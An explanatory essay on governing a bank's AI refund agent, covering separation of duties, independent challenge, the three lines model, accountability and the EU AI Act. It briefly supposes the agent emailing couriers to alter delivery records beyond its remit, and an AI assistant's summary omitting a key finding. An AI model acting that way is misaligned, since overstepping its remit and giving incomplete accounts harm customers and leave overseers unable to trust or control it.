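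Separation of duties splits a process into steps and gives them to different people. For example, a disputes handler who adds a new card to a customer's account can't also approve a refund to it. The agent fits this rule badly because, for the 36,000 monthly claims of £200 or less, it decides the claim, sends the money and records what it did. An auditor would object if a clerk had those powers. The bank lets the agent have them because each sum is small and its finance department checks the payment ledger separately.

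Dual control requires two authorised people for a single step. Suppose one administrator at the bank enters a change to the agent's limit from £200 to £500, and a second must confirm it. This protects the bank from a typing error or a corrupt administrator, but it doesn't establish whether £500 is a sensible limit.

Independent validation is a test of the system by people who neither built it nor depend on it. Before release, the bank's validators could run the agent on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes they know, count its mistakes and see which customers those mistakes affect.

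Independent challenge is critical review by people with the competence, standing and incentive to say no. A compliance officer might accept the validators' finding that the agent is right 98% of the time, but still ask why it should decide claims from recently bereaved customers, or why the test included no claims made by phone. If she has the standing, she can hold the launch until she gets an answer.

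### Where the ideas come from

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave an early version of this idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their design principle of "separation of privilege" holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. Despite its name, the principle is closer to dual control than to separation of duties.

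Separation of duties is much older in bookkeeping. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies mainly want to keep information secret, whereas businesses mainly want to keep their records correct. In their example of a purchase, different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Somebody who could do all four alone could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a procedure should not be able to run it. At the bank, this would bar the person who writes the agent's instructions from approving the refunds it recommends. They accepted that colluding employees can defeat the rule.

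Both papers deal largely with dishonesty and accidents. US bank regulators added a different concern, that an honest and careful person may trust a bad model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them dealt with. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

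The 2011 guidance was fairly specific about incentives, competence and influence. Separating challengers from the model's development and paying them for the quality of their criticism both strengthen their incentives. Validators should understand the model's technical workings and the business that uses it. Their influence comes from explicit authority, stature and the support of senior management. A validator with a doctorate in statistics would be competent but would lack influence if they had no route to anyone above the head of disputes.

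### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), "objective experts" carry out effective challenge by evaluating model risk and bringing about changes throughout a model's life. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

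The three ingredients have therefore survived, but the new text puts less weight on structure. In 2011 the regulators wrote that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passed. In the new validation section, they omit that sentence and write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They also omit the 2011 advice on validators' pay from the validation and governance sections, although they still list misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict to manage.

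The Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence is not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes, so this is a smaller reversal than it seems. But a bank that wants to put its validators under the head of the business they check can more easily cite the 2026 text in support. The new text also accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime, though the business itself will usually declare the need urgent.

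The new guidance would not cover the refund agent even if the invented bank were American. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) quotes the president of the American Bankers Association welcoming the exclusion as a help to responsible innovation. An opinion piece in American Banker was less positive, arguing that the job of governing agents now falls to every existing function, from procurement to internal audit, and that each must revise its assumptions.

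The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation and more direct human oversight. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or an update from a supplier. The bank's validators would then have to revalidate the system after each such change, which makes their independence harder to maintain because they would be working alongside the agent's developers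 most weeks.

The framework creates no new requirements. For now, a US bank can draw only on principles written for other models and some considerations written for examiners when deciding how separate an agent's reviewers should be.

### Barings

Barings Bank is the standard example of what can happen when one person holds too many duties. Nick Leeson ran both its futures trading in Singapore and the settlement office that confirmed, recorded and paid for the trades. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888. By the time the bank collapsed in February 1995, the losses had reached £827 million, more than all its capital. An independent head of settlement would have had to ask whose trades were in that account.

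The official inquiry by the Board of Banking Supervision, published later that year, found that Barings' internal auditors had visited Singapore in the summer of 1994. They warned that Leeson could start transactions and then have them settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended that he give up the settlement work, but he was still in charge of it when the bank failed. Head office in London had also sent Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds that it couldn't properly match to customers' trades. Leeson's reported profits were excellent, so his superiors had little reason to press him.

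Barings therefore had reviewers outside Leeson's control, and they identified the right problem months before the collapse, but they lacked the influence to make anybody act on it. In January 1995, the bank's oversight functions would still have looked orderly on a chart.

### Does a separate reviewer correct the bias?

The argument for separating the reviewers of an AI system is that people who gain from a deployment judge it leniently, and a reviewer with different incentives corrects for this. The people who run the system therefore should not decide whether it is good enough.

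The first premise is plausible, but "leniently" is too simple. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that users of a model challenge it, sometimes usefully, when its results hurt them. They are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their measured performance or pay. Suppose the operations manager's bonus depends on the cost of refunds and the length of the queue. If the agent wrongly pays 300 claims and wrongly refuses another 300, she has a strong reason to fix the wrong payments. The wrong refusals save money, so she could overlook them without being dishonest, even while being strict about the wrong payments.

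This observation comes from regulators' experience, and the guidance offers no measurements to support it. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial on the trade website Risk.net, also notes that firms typically reward business staff for taking risk rather than managing it. Operational risk managers told the site that senior managers had shown little interest when asked to assess their own risks and controls. Still, the size of the bias will depend on how managers' performance is measured. A manager who has to answer for wrong refusals and sees them in her figures has much less reason to overlook them.

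The second premise is weaker, because a reviewer with different incentives can be biased too. The security officer answers for a data breach but not for a customer who waits three weeks for £90, so he may refuse changes that would do more good than harm. His bias and the operations manager's don't automatically cancel out. If the security officer has the final say, the agent may never get a useful tool, and if the operations manager has it, the security officer's objections may change nothing. Somebody has to answer for both the breach and the wait, which is a reason to send the hard cases to the governance committee.

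A separate reviewer needs competence and influence as well as different incentives, because she corrects the bias only if she can recognise a problem and make somebody fix it. Participants told the Bank of England about second-line staff who lacked AI expertise. Such staff could be independent and still miss an error in the agent's tool calls. At Barings, the auditors saw the danger but had too little influence to remove it.

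Even if both premises are granted, the roles need not be split completely. It matters more that an independent party gives the verdict than that it does all the work. The developers and users of a system know things that outsiders would take months to learn. The 2011 guidance allowed them to do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and added its own tests. At the bank, the operations manager's team could assemble the old claims and run the agent on them. The validators would then check how the team chose the claims, add some that it left out, and give the verdict.

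Even if everyone in the department judges the agent fairly, the bank still needs a rule against fraud that stops one person from both adding a card and approving a refund to it. This separation takes little effort because the payment software can enforce it on every case. Independent challenge takes skilled people's time, so it makes sense to save it for decisions such as a new model or a higher limit.

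### The dispute over the three lines model

The three lines model applies this reasoning to a whole organisation. It separates the business from the functions that challenge it, and both from internal audit. Many banks adopted it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of the respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

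Users complain about the model a good deal. The Risk.net editorial describes a London conference where senior risk managers called it both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Risk specialists who sit inside a business team are hard to place in one line, and so is the bank's security officer. If he designs the agent's permissions and later challenges them, he is reviewing his own work.

The second line can also be too close to the business or too far from it. The business makes the money and has the power, so risk managers who work alongside it every day may give in to it too easily. Those who keep their distance may stop helping it solve problems. Schuett reports further criticisms from the literature that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. More layers also take more money and time.

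The strongest criticism of the model for AI is that it gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who have studied the model in finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A disputes manager who knows that compliance will review the agent's treatment of vulnerable customers may stop checking it herself, while compliance, which reviews a sample once a month, may assume that she checks every day. The model makes the risk her responsibility, but that is easy to forget when the organisation chart shows "risk management" in a separate box.

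Schuett accepts that these are real shortcomings but denies that they count against the model as a whole. Its users have revised it in response. Alternatives that add supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, or that have five lines of assurance, would complicate the model further and are far less popular. He concludes that companies should ask how to implement the model well, since its effect probably depends mostly on implementation.

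The weakness of this defence is that any failure can be blamed on bad implementation. The evidence can't settle the matter, since Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. One study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial results, but profitable companies can also afford more risk managers. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. But the sample was small, and managers who have just been through an audit might well want to believe that it helped.

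Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, argues that the model remains valid for AI agents if each line works inside the process itself. The business must be able to say in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide. The second line turns words like "fairness" into thresholds, such as how much drift triggers a review, and specifies the evidence to keep. Auditors trace real cases from input to action.

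At the bank, the operations manager could act on a rule that she must pause refusals of phone claims if their error rate stays above 4% for two weeks, but not on a second-line policy that the agent must "treat customers fairly". The bank could also use the rule to identify who had failed if the rate reached 7% and the refusals continued. Serine, who co-founded KLA Digital, argues from practice and gives no data on results. But her version answers the complaint about blurred boundaries better than a new chart would, because it assigns tasks that somebody can later check.

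### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett applies the model to companies that develop frontier AI systems. In a research laboratory, the first line starts with the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. In a large technology company, it starts with the managers who develop each AI product. Responsibility rises through middle managers to executives such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The chief risk officer needs to report separately to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that bad news doesn't have to pass through the people who want to launch the system.

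In 2022, Schuett wrote that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, but that neither they nor the medium-sized laboratories seemed to have adopted the three lines model. He relied on public documents and may have missed internal arrangements, and the laboratories have grown enormously since. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argued that such a team could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate view of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it.

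An internal auditor at an AI laboratory wouldn't need to repeat the safety tests on a new model. The Federal Reserve and other banking agencies make the same distinction for banks, where internal audit generally evaluates whether validation is rigorous and effective instead of repeating it. The auditor could take the last ten model releases and list every objection the testers raised. For each objection, she would look for a reply, a change to the model or the launch, and, if nothing changed, the name of whoever decided to go ahead. If the testers withdrew most of their objections in the final two days before launch, she would want to ask them why.

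This work is harder at a laboratory than at a bank. Few auditors can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good, and many of the people who can are employees who helped build the model or hold shares in the company. Schuett argues that evidence from other industries may not carry over, because AI companies concentrate on research and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader than those of most products. Outside specialists could help the auditor with technical judgments, but she doesn't need them to check whether anyone answered the objections.

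### When the separation is only nominal

Reviewers with separate job titles can still report to the same person as the developers whose work they check. Suppose the bank's validators and the refund agent's developers both report to the operations director, who has promised the board that the new version will launch in March. In February, the validators find that the new version handles cancelled subscriptions badly. They can record the problem, but the director decides whether to delay the launch and later writes their performance reviews. The validators need a way to take the finding to somebody who hasn't promised the board a March launch.

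A shared bonus can do the same damage across two departments. If compliance staff and disputes staff both receive a bonus of 10% of their salary when the agent handles 90% of claims without human help, each claim a compliance officer sends back to a person makes her less likely to get the bonus. The bank could instead reward her for the quality of her reviews, as SR 11-7 recommended for validators. It shouldn't simply pay her per objection, because that would encourage her to raise unwarranted ones.

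Reviewers with different managers and pay may still rely on the same information. Suppose the disputes department prepares the evidence for everyone who signs off the new version, and the test set contains only claims from the website. Security, compliance and the validators could all examine that evidence honestly, and none of them would discover how the agent treats people who phone. At least one reviewer should be able to draw cases directly from the bank's systems without asking the department whose agent is under review.

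AI tools make this problem easier to create and harder to spot. The validation report for the new version might run to 80 pages, so each function asks the bank's AI assistant for a summary. The assistant leaves out a paragraph about customers whose call transcripts lack an order number. Three people then approve the release for apparently separate reasons, but none of them has seen that paragraph. Their agreement adds little to the chance of catching the error, because they all depend on the same summary. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should similarly assess the combined risk when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods, because one fault could affect them all.

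The bank could let reviewers use the assistant to find passages but require each reviewer to read a different part of the original. The compliance officer would read the results for vulnerable customers in full, and the security officer would read the tests of the agent's permissions. Using two different AI tools would help somewhat, but tools built on the same underlying model may omit the same things. A second agent that approves the first one's refunds has the same weakness, and an engineer who can edit both agents' instructions can bypass the separation of duties alone.

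A reviewer's record gives some indication of whether she is independent in practice. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested in 2011 that a pattern of changes made as a result of validation may demonstrate influence. The bank could look at the last 20 releases and exceptions that compliance reviewed and count how many compliance delayed, narrowed or stopped. A count of zero might mean that the proposals were all good, particularly if the operations manager consults compliance early and drops the bad ones. If the count is zero, the auditor should ask for the drafts. If the drafts show no sign of compliance's comments, compliance is probably separate from operations only on the organization chart.

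## Who is accountable when several people sign

Having separate reviewers means that several people sign the same decision. Suppose the supplier of the invented bank's refund agent releases a new model in April. The operations manager, the security officer, the compliance officer and the head of validation all sign the release, and the operations director gives the final approval. Over the next three weeks, the agent wrongly refuses 900 claims, averaging £70 each, from customers who phoned. When a newspaper asks who is responsible for the £63,000, each of the five can truthfully say that four others also signed.

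### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean that someone did the work, that they had the authority to stop it, that they have to answer for it, or that they are legally liable for it. At the bank, these responsibilities fall on different people.

The agent refused the claims. The staff who did the work were the engineers who installed the new model and the disputes team that ran it.

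The compliance officer also had the authority to suspend refusals of phone claims, and the operations manager could have taken the agent off disputes altogether. That authority alone doesn't make either of them blameworthy, because blame depends partly on whether they knew, or should have known, about the refusals.

The operations director is accountable for the refusals. An accountable person is the named individual who must answer for an outcome, whoever did the work. The director must explain to the board and the regulator what happened and why the bank released the model, and could lose their bonus or job.

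The bank is legally liable. The customers have contracts with the bank, so the bank repays them, and none of the five signatories owes anyone the £63,000. The bank may try to recover the money from its supplier, but the customers needn't wait for that. Legal 500 reports that, under guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, using a third-party supplier does not transfer responsibility for what an agent does. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

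The division works badly when someone has to answer for something they could not stop. If only the supplier could restore the old model, the operations director would have to explain three weeks of wrong refusals, even though they had spent two of those weeks asking for help.

### What a responsibility chart records

Many organisations write these divisions down in a responsibility chart, or RACI chart, named after its four roles. The responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for it. The organisation consults some people beforehand and informs others afterwards. Several people can share the work, but the usual rule allows only one accountable person for each activity. The invented bank's chart might look like this:

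| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new model | Engineers | Operations director | Security officer, compliance officer, head of validation | Governance committee |
| Run the agent on daily claims | Disputes staff | Operations manager | Security officer, about access | Compliance officer |
| Decide a refund above £200 | The reviewer on the case | Operations manager | Nobody, in routine cases | Customer |
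| Compare refusals across customer groups | Compliance analysts | Compliance officer | Operations manager | Governance committee |

The agent does most of the work but isn't in the chart. If the bank wrote "AI agent" in the second column, nobody would know whom to ask for a correction.

The chart doesn't show who has the authority to stop something. The compliance officer, who can hold up a release, appears in the same column as someone whose opinion the director may ignore. The bank could add a column headed "may stop it". A column for legal liability wouldn't be useful, because contracts and statutes determine liability regardless of what the bank writes in the chart.

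A chart also covers only the activities that somebody thought to list. Nobody at the bank was assigned to check how a new model handles phone transcripts. The engineers thought validation covered this, and the validators thought daily monitoring did.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. The same reasoning applies to the April release. The engineers installed the model they were told to install, the validators tested the claims they had, the compliance officer relied on the validators, and the director relied on all of them. If blame requires that one person both knew enough and controlled enough to prevent the refusals, nobody is to blame, even though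 the bank wronged 900 customers.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after it sailed with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain had been on the car deck but didn't consider closing the doors part of his duties. The captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. The public inquiry found fault at every level of the company, but a later manslaughter prosecution of the company and seven individuals collapsed.

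Thompson himself gave the best reply. He argued that officials are responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance is no excuse if they should have known better. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made this last point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he denied that responsibility is like a bucket that empties as people take their share. Thompson rejected the idea that the person at the top should simply take the blame, because leaders can turn this into a ritual that ends the inquiry and does them little harm. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the official who pushed for a bad policy like the one who argued against it.

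An auditor at the bank can therefore ask what each signatory contributed, knew and should have known. If the head of validation knew that the test set contained only claims from the website and signed without mentioning it, he bears much of the responsibility. The security officer, who checked the agent's permissions and found them in order, bears very little of it.

Four competent reviews can still leave something unchecked. If everyone took reasonable care, examining each person's contribution won't identify anyone at fault. The bank can address this only in advance, by assigning someone to identify what none of the reviews covers.

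### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. Machines that learn while in use change in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

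The refund agent doesn't quite fit this description, because its underlying model stays fixed between releases. But nobody at the bank or the supplier can predict how it will interpret a particular phone transcript, so Matthias's argument still applies.

The argument requires too much foresight, though. The bank couldn't have predicted which claims the new model would get wrong, but it knew there would be some, and it chose to give the model 40,000 claims a month anyway. Someone who lends a car to a learner is partly to blame for a crash, even if they couldn't have predicted where it would happen. The technology ethicist Deborah Johnson adds in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people's choices create a responsibility gap, however complex the machine is. Companies and legislators can decide who will answer for a technology before anyone uses it, and can refuse to use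 it if nobody will.

Managers have always been accountable for people whose thinking they couldn't inspect. Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" in a November 2026 speech. According to Legal 500, he emphasised that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that whoever receives a task pursues something other than what the person delegating it wanted. The comparison between staff and AI has limits, since a bank can question a clerk, and a clerk who wants to keep the job has a reason to be careful.

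Matthias's argument is more persuasive when an agent acts in a way that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the refund agent started emailing couriers, asking them to change their delivery records. It might be harsh to blame the director for failing to prevent the first email. The bank could still be liable, because the law often makes companies pay without proof that anyone was at fault. The excuse would work only once, since the bank would have to watch for such emails afterwards.

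### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described cases in which one person takes too much of the blame. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that automation spreads control over many people and machines, but that the public and the courts still look for the nearest human to blame, who may have had little control over what happened.

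One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed human error, although the operators had acted on a misleading light.

The invented bank could treat Reviewer 12 the same way. If the £340 claim for the undelivered table turns out to be fraudulent, the bank can tell the newspaper that a trained member of staff approved the payment, without mentioning that her screen showed one line of text and a green button.

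The main objection to Elish is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified her inattention as the probable cause. If organisations excused everybody in her position because automation makes people complacent, safety drivers would have less reason to watch the road.

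But the NTSB also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but she also took blame that belonged partly to her employer. Elish's argument is therefore best read as a reason to keep investigating after finding the operator's mistake, not as a reason to clear the operator.

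Comparing a reviewer with her colleagues helps to divide the blame. Reviewer 12 took thirteen seconds, far less than most of the others. She could have looked longer, and the bank can fairly criticise her for not doing so. If all the reviewers took thirteen seconds because the bank wanted several hundred approvals a day from each, whoever set that target would deserve most of the criticism.

### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

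UK financial regulation responds to the problem of many hands by naming one accountable person in advance. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the industry after the financial crisis, reported that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. By then, the regulator had fined only one executive, the head of corporate lending, over the failure of the bank HBOS.

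The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Under the regime, the people who run a firm need approval for their roles from either the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Firms themselves must certify that certain less senior staff, whose jobs could seriously harm the firm or its customers, are fit to do them. Conduct rules apply to both groups and to most other employees.

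Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for. A bank also has to keep a map of how the statements fit together, so that regulators can spot an activity that no one answers for. The regime has no separate role for AI. Technology usually falls under the chief operations function, which the operations director holds at the invented bank.

The usefulness of the statements can depend on their wording. Suppose the director's statement covers "technology and operations" and another executive's covers "customer outcomes". After the 900 refusals, each executive could say the other was accountable. The bank could avoid this by making the director responsible for "the disputes process, including decisions made by automated systems".

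If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can hold a senior manager, such as the director, to account under the regime's duty of responsibility. It can do so only if it shows that the manager was responsible for the activity and failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The law as first drafted would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament reversed this before it applied to anyone. The regulator is supposed to consider what the manager knew or should have known at the time, without hindsight.

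For the April release, reasonable steps would probably include reading the validators' findings, asking which customers the tests left out, and making sure somebody would watch the refusal rate after launch. The conduct rules allow the director to delegate this work, but only to a suitable person and with effective oversight. If the director asked about phone claims and the head of validation wrongly replied that the tests covered them, the director may well have done enough. The bank would then get an explanation from the director, as its named person, and the regulator would have no case against the director. This is fair to the director, though it may not satisfy the 900 customers.

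### Answering for a system one can't inspect

Few operations directors could read a language model's code, and those who could would learn little from it about how the model treats a phone transcript. Many also use a supplier's model that they aren't allowed to examine. It seems unfair to hold them accountable for the model.

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca suggests how a regulator might see this. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The move left many customers unable to get into their accounts. A sister company, SABIS, had built the new system with the help of dozens of its own suppliers. In 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised this outsourcing properly. Part of its complaint was that TSB had accepted SABIS's assurances about its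 readiness without enough evidence, though it didn't expect Abarca to check the software himself.

By that standard, a named person can answer for a system they can't inspect, as long as they can test what it does and refuse to use it. The operations director could have had the new model run on 500 old phone claims without knowing how it worked. Regulators seem to accept this. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the FCA expects senior managers to understand AI risks well enough to oversee them, but doesn't expect them to become technical specialists.

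Firms' dependence on suppliers makes even this modest standard hard to meet. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought, according to Lewis Silkin. Bought systems made up 53% of the systems firms considered highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for these. Firms can reasonably ask suppliers for assurances, and they may also have run their own tests, but a director who had only the supplier's letter as evidence would be in much the same position as Abarca.

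It is also unclear how much testing is enough. In the opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the FCA's published findings on AI practice do little to clarify its expectations. There have been few published enforcement cases against senior managers, and Abarca's case concerned a conventional computer system, which a bank can test against a specification. An agent that gives different answers to two wordings of the same claim is harder to test, so a director could do everything the TSB case suggests and still miss the phone problem.

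Sometimes the honest response is to refuse the role. If the supplier can change the model without notice, and the contract gives the bank no right to test the change or return to the old version, the director is answering for another company's decisions. Gaube and colleagues' warning about people who are held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent applies as much to a well-paid executive as to Reviewer 12.

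### What firms report

The regulators' surveys show that UK financial firms name accountable people, and tend to name several. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Of those using AI, 84% said they had an accountable person or persons for their AI framework, making this the most common of the 16 governance measures listed. However, a person accountable for a framework isn't necessarily accountable for any particular system built under it.

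For individual uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms named executive leadership as accountable, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named the business staff who used the system. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. These firms may have divided responsibility clearly, with developers building the system and executives answering for it, but listed both as "accountable" because the survey's answers don't separate the senses of the word. Or they may have had three owners for one system, in which case a regulator asking about a bad decision could get three different answers.

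The survey that followed, published on 26 October 2026, had 196 respondents, 105 of whom answered every question. Lewis Silkin reports that most firms had formal accountability structures and that business leaders and executive management were typically responsible, but gives no percentages for this. Lewis Silkin does report that 84% of firms had centralised governance or model-risk forums. The match with the 84% from 2024 is a coincidence, since a forum is a group rather than a named person. These results therefore don't show whether single ownership has become more or less common.

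Other comparisons between the two years also need care. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but also that the regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Both years' results also relied on firms' descriptions of their own arrangements.

The 2026 survey suggests that accountable managers often lack evidence. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. At the other firms, a senior manager might have trouble explaining how they would have noticed 900 wrong refusals.

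Outside finance, naming one person seems less usual. A survey by the consultancy KPMG, described in ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*, found that 39% of UK organisations make a named executive responsible for AI decisions and another 25% give that responsibility to the chief executive or the executive committee. KPMG adds these figures to get 64% with accountability at the top, compared with 54% in other countries. But the 25% includes both firms where one person is accountable and firms where a committee is. The respondents were senior leaders describing their own companies, and KPMG sells advice on the subject.

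### One owner, or everybody?

The Senior Managers Regime favours one accountable owner with many reviewers. Under collective responsibility, all five signatories of the April release would be equally accountable for it, as cabinet ministers are for cabinet decisions.

A single owner knows before the launch that they will have to explain any failure, so they have a reason to look for gaps between the reviews. They can also decide when security and compliance disagree. Five equal signatories have less reason to look for gaps, and each may rely on the others' checks. They also have no obvious way to settle a dispute.

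Single ownership can also make the reviewers careless, since the blame will fall on someone else. It may misdescribe the decision, too. If the governance committee pushed the April release through over the director's doubts, it would be odd for the director alone to answer for it. And a bank can dismiss its named person without changing how it tests models.

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the best case for holding the organisation responsible as well. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he uses the *Herald* as one of his examples and argues that a company can be fit to be held responsible in its own right. If only individuals could be held responsible, a group might do something terrible while each member had a decent excuse, and members would have an incentive to organise their work so that everyone always had one. His argument supports penalising the company as well as individuals,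 so it is compatible with having a single owner. In the TSB case, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million before the PRA fined Abarca.

There is little direct evidence on which arrangement works better. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation didn't compare them with similar banks outside the regime.

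One owner still seems preferable for a decision like the April release, because somebody has to decide whether to launch and quickly reverse the decision if it was wrong. The owner needs the power to do both. Reviewers should answer only for their own reviews, since the security officer can't vouch for how callers are treated.

Collective responsibility makes more sense for setting the limits the owner works within. The governance committee can reasonably settle together whether an agent should decide claims from recently bereaved customers at all, because that depends on what the bank owes people. The minutes should still record how each member voted, because Thompson's objection applies to committees too. A member who argued against the policy shouldn't have to answer for it as if she had proposed it.

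Reviewers can make the owner's responsibility clearer by writing down what they examined. If the compliance officer only signs her name, the director can assume that she checked everything. If she also writes "phone claims not tested", the director has to delay the launch or explain later why the bank went ahead.

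## What laws and regulators require

The invented bank chose to collect five signatures for its April release. No UK rule requires that number, and few rules anywhere set one. Regulators more often require an organisation to put a competent person in charge of a system, keep records of what the system does and be able to stop it. The EU's AI Act covers these requirements in the most detail.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

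The Act's duties depend on whether a company is a system's provider or its deployer. The duties on logs and oversight apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't one, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers judging people's creditworthiness but has no entry for card disputes. If the bank had a Dublin branch that scored loan applicants with a system it bought, the supplier would be the provider of a high-risk system and the branch would be the deployer.

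The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the supplier to build a system that can log events automatically throughout its life. The log must capture events that help people notice a new risk or a substantial change to the system. It must also support the supplier's monitoring after the sale and the branch's monitoring in daily use.

For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields a log must contain. The provider decides whether to record the model version or how long a loan officer looked at a score. The article does not expressly require the log to name the officer who accepted the score or to give the reason, so a lawful log could contain much less than the one for the £340 table. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.

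The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

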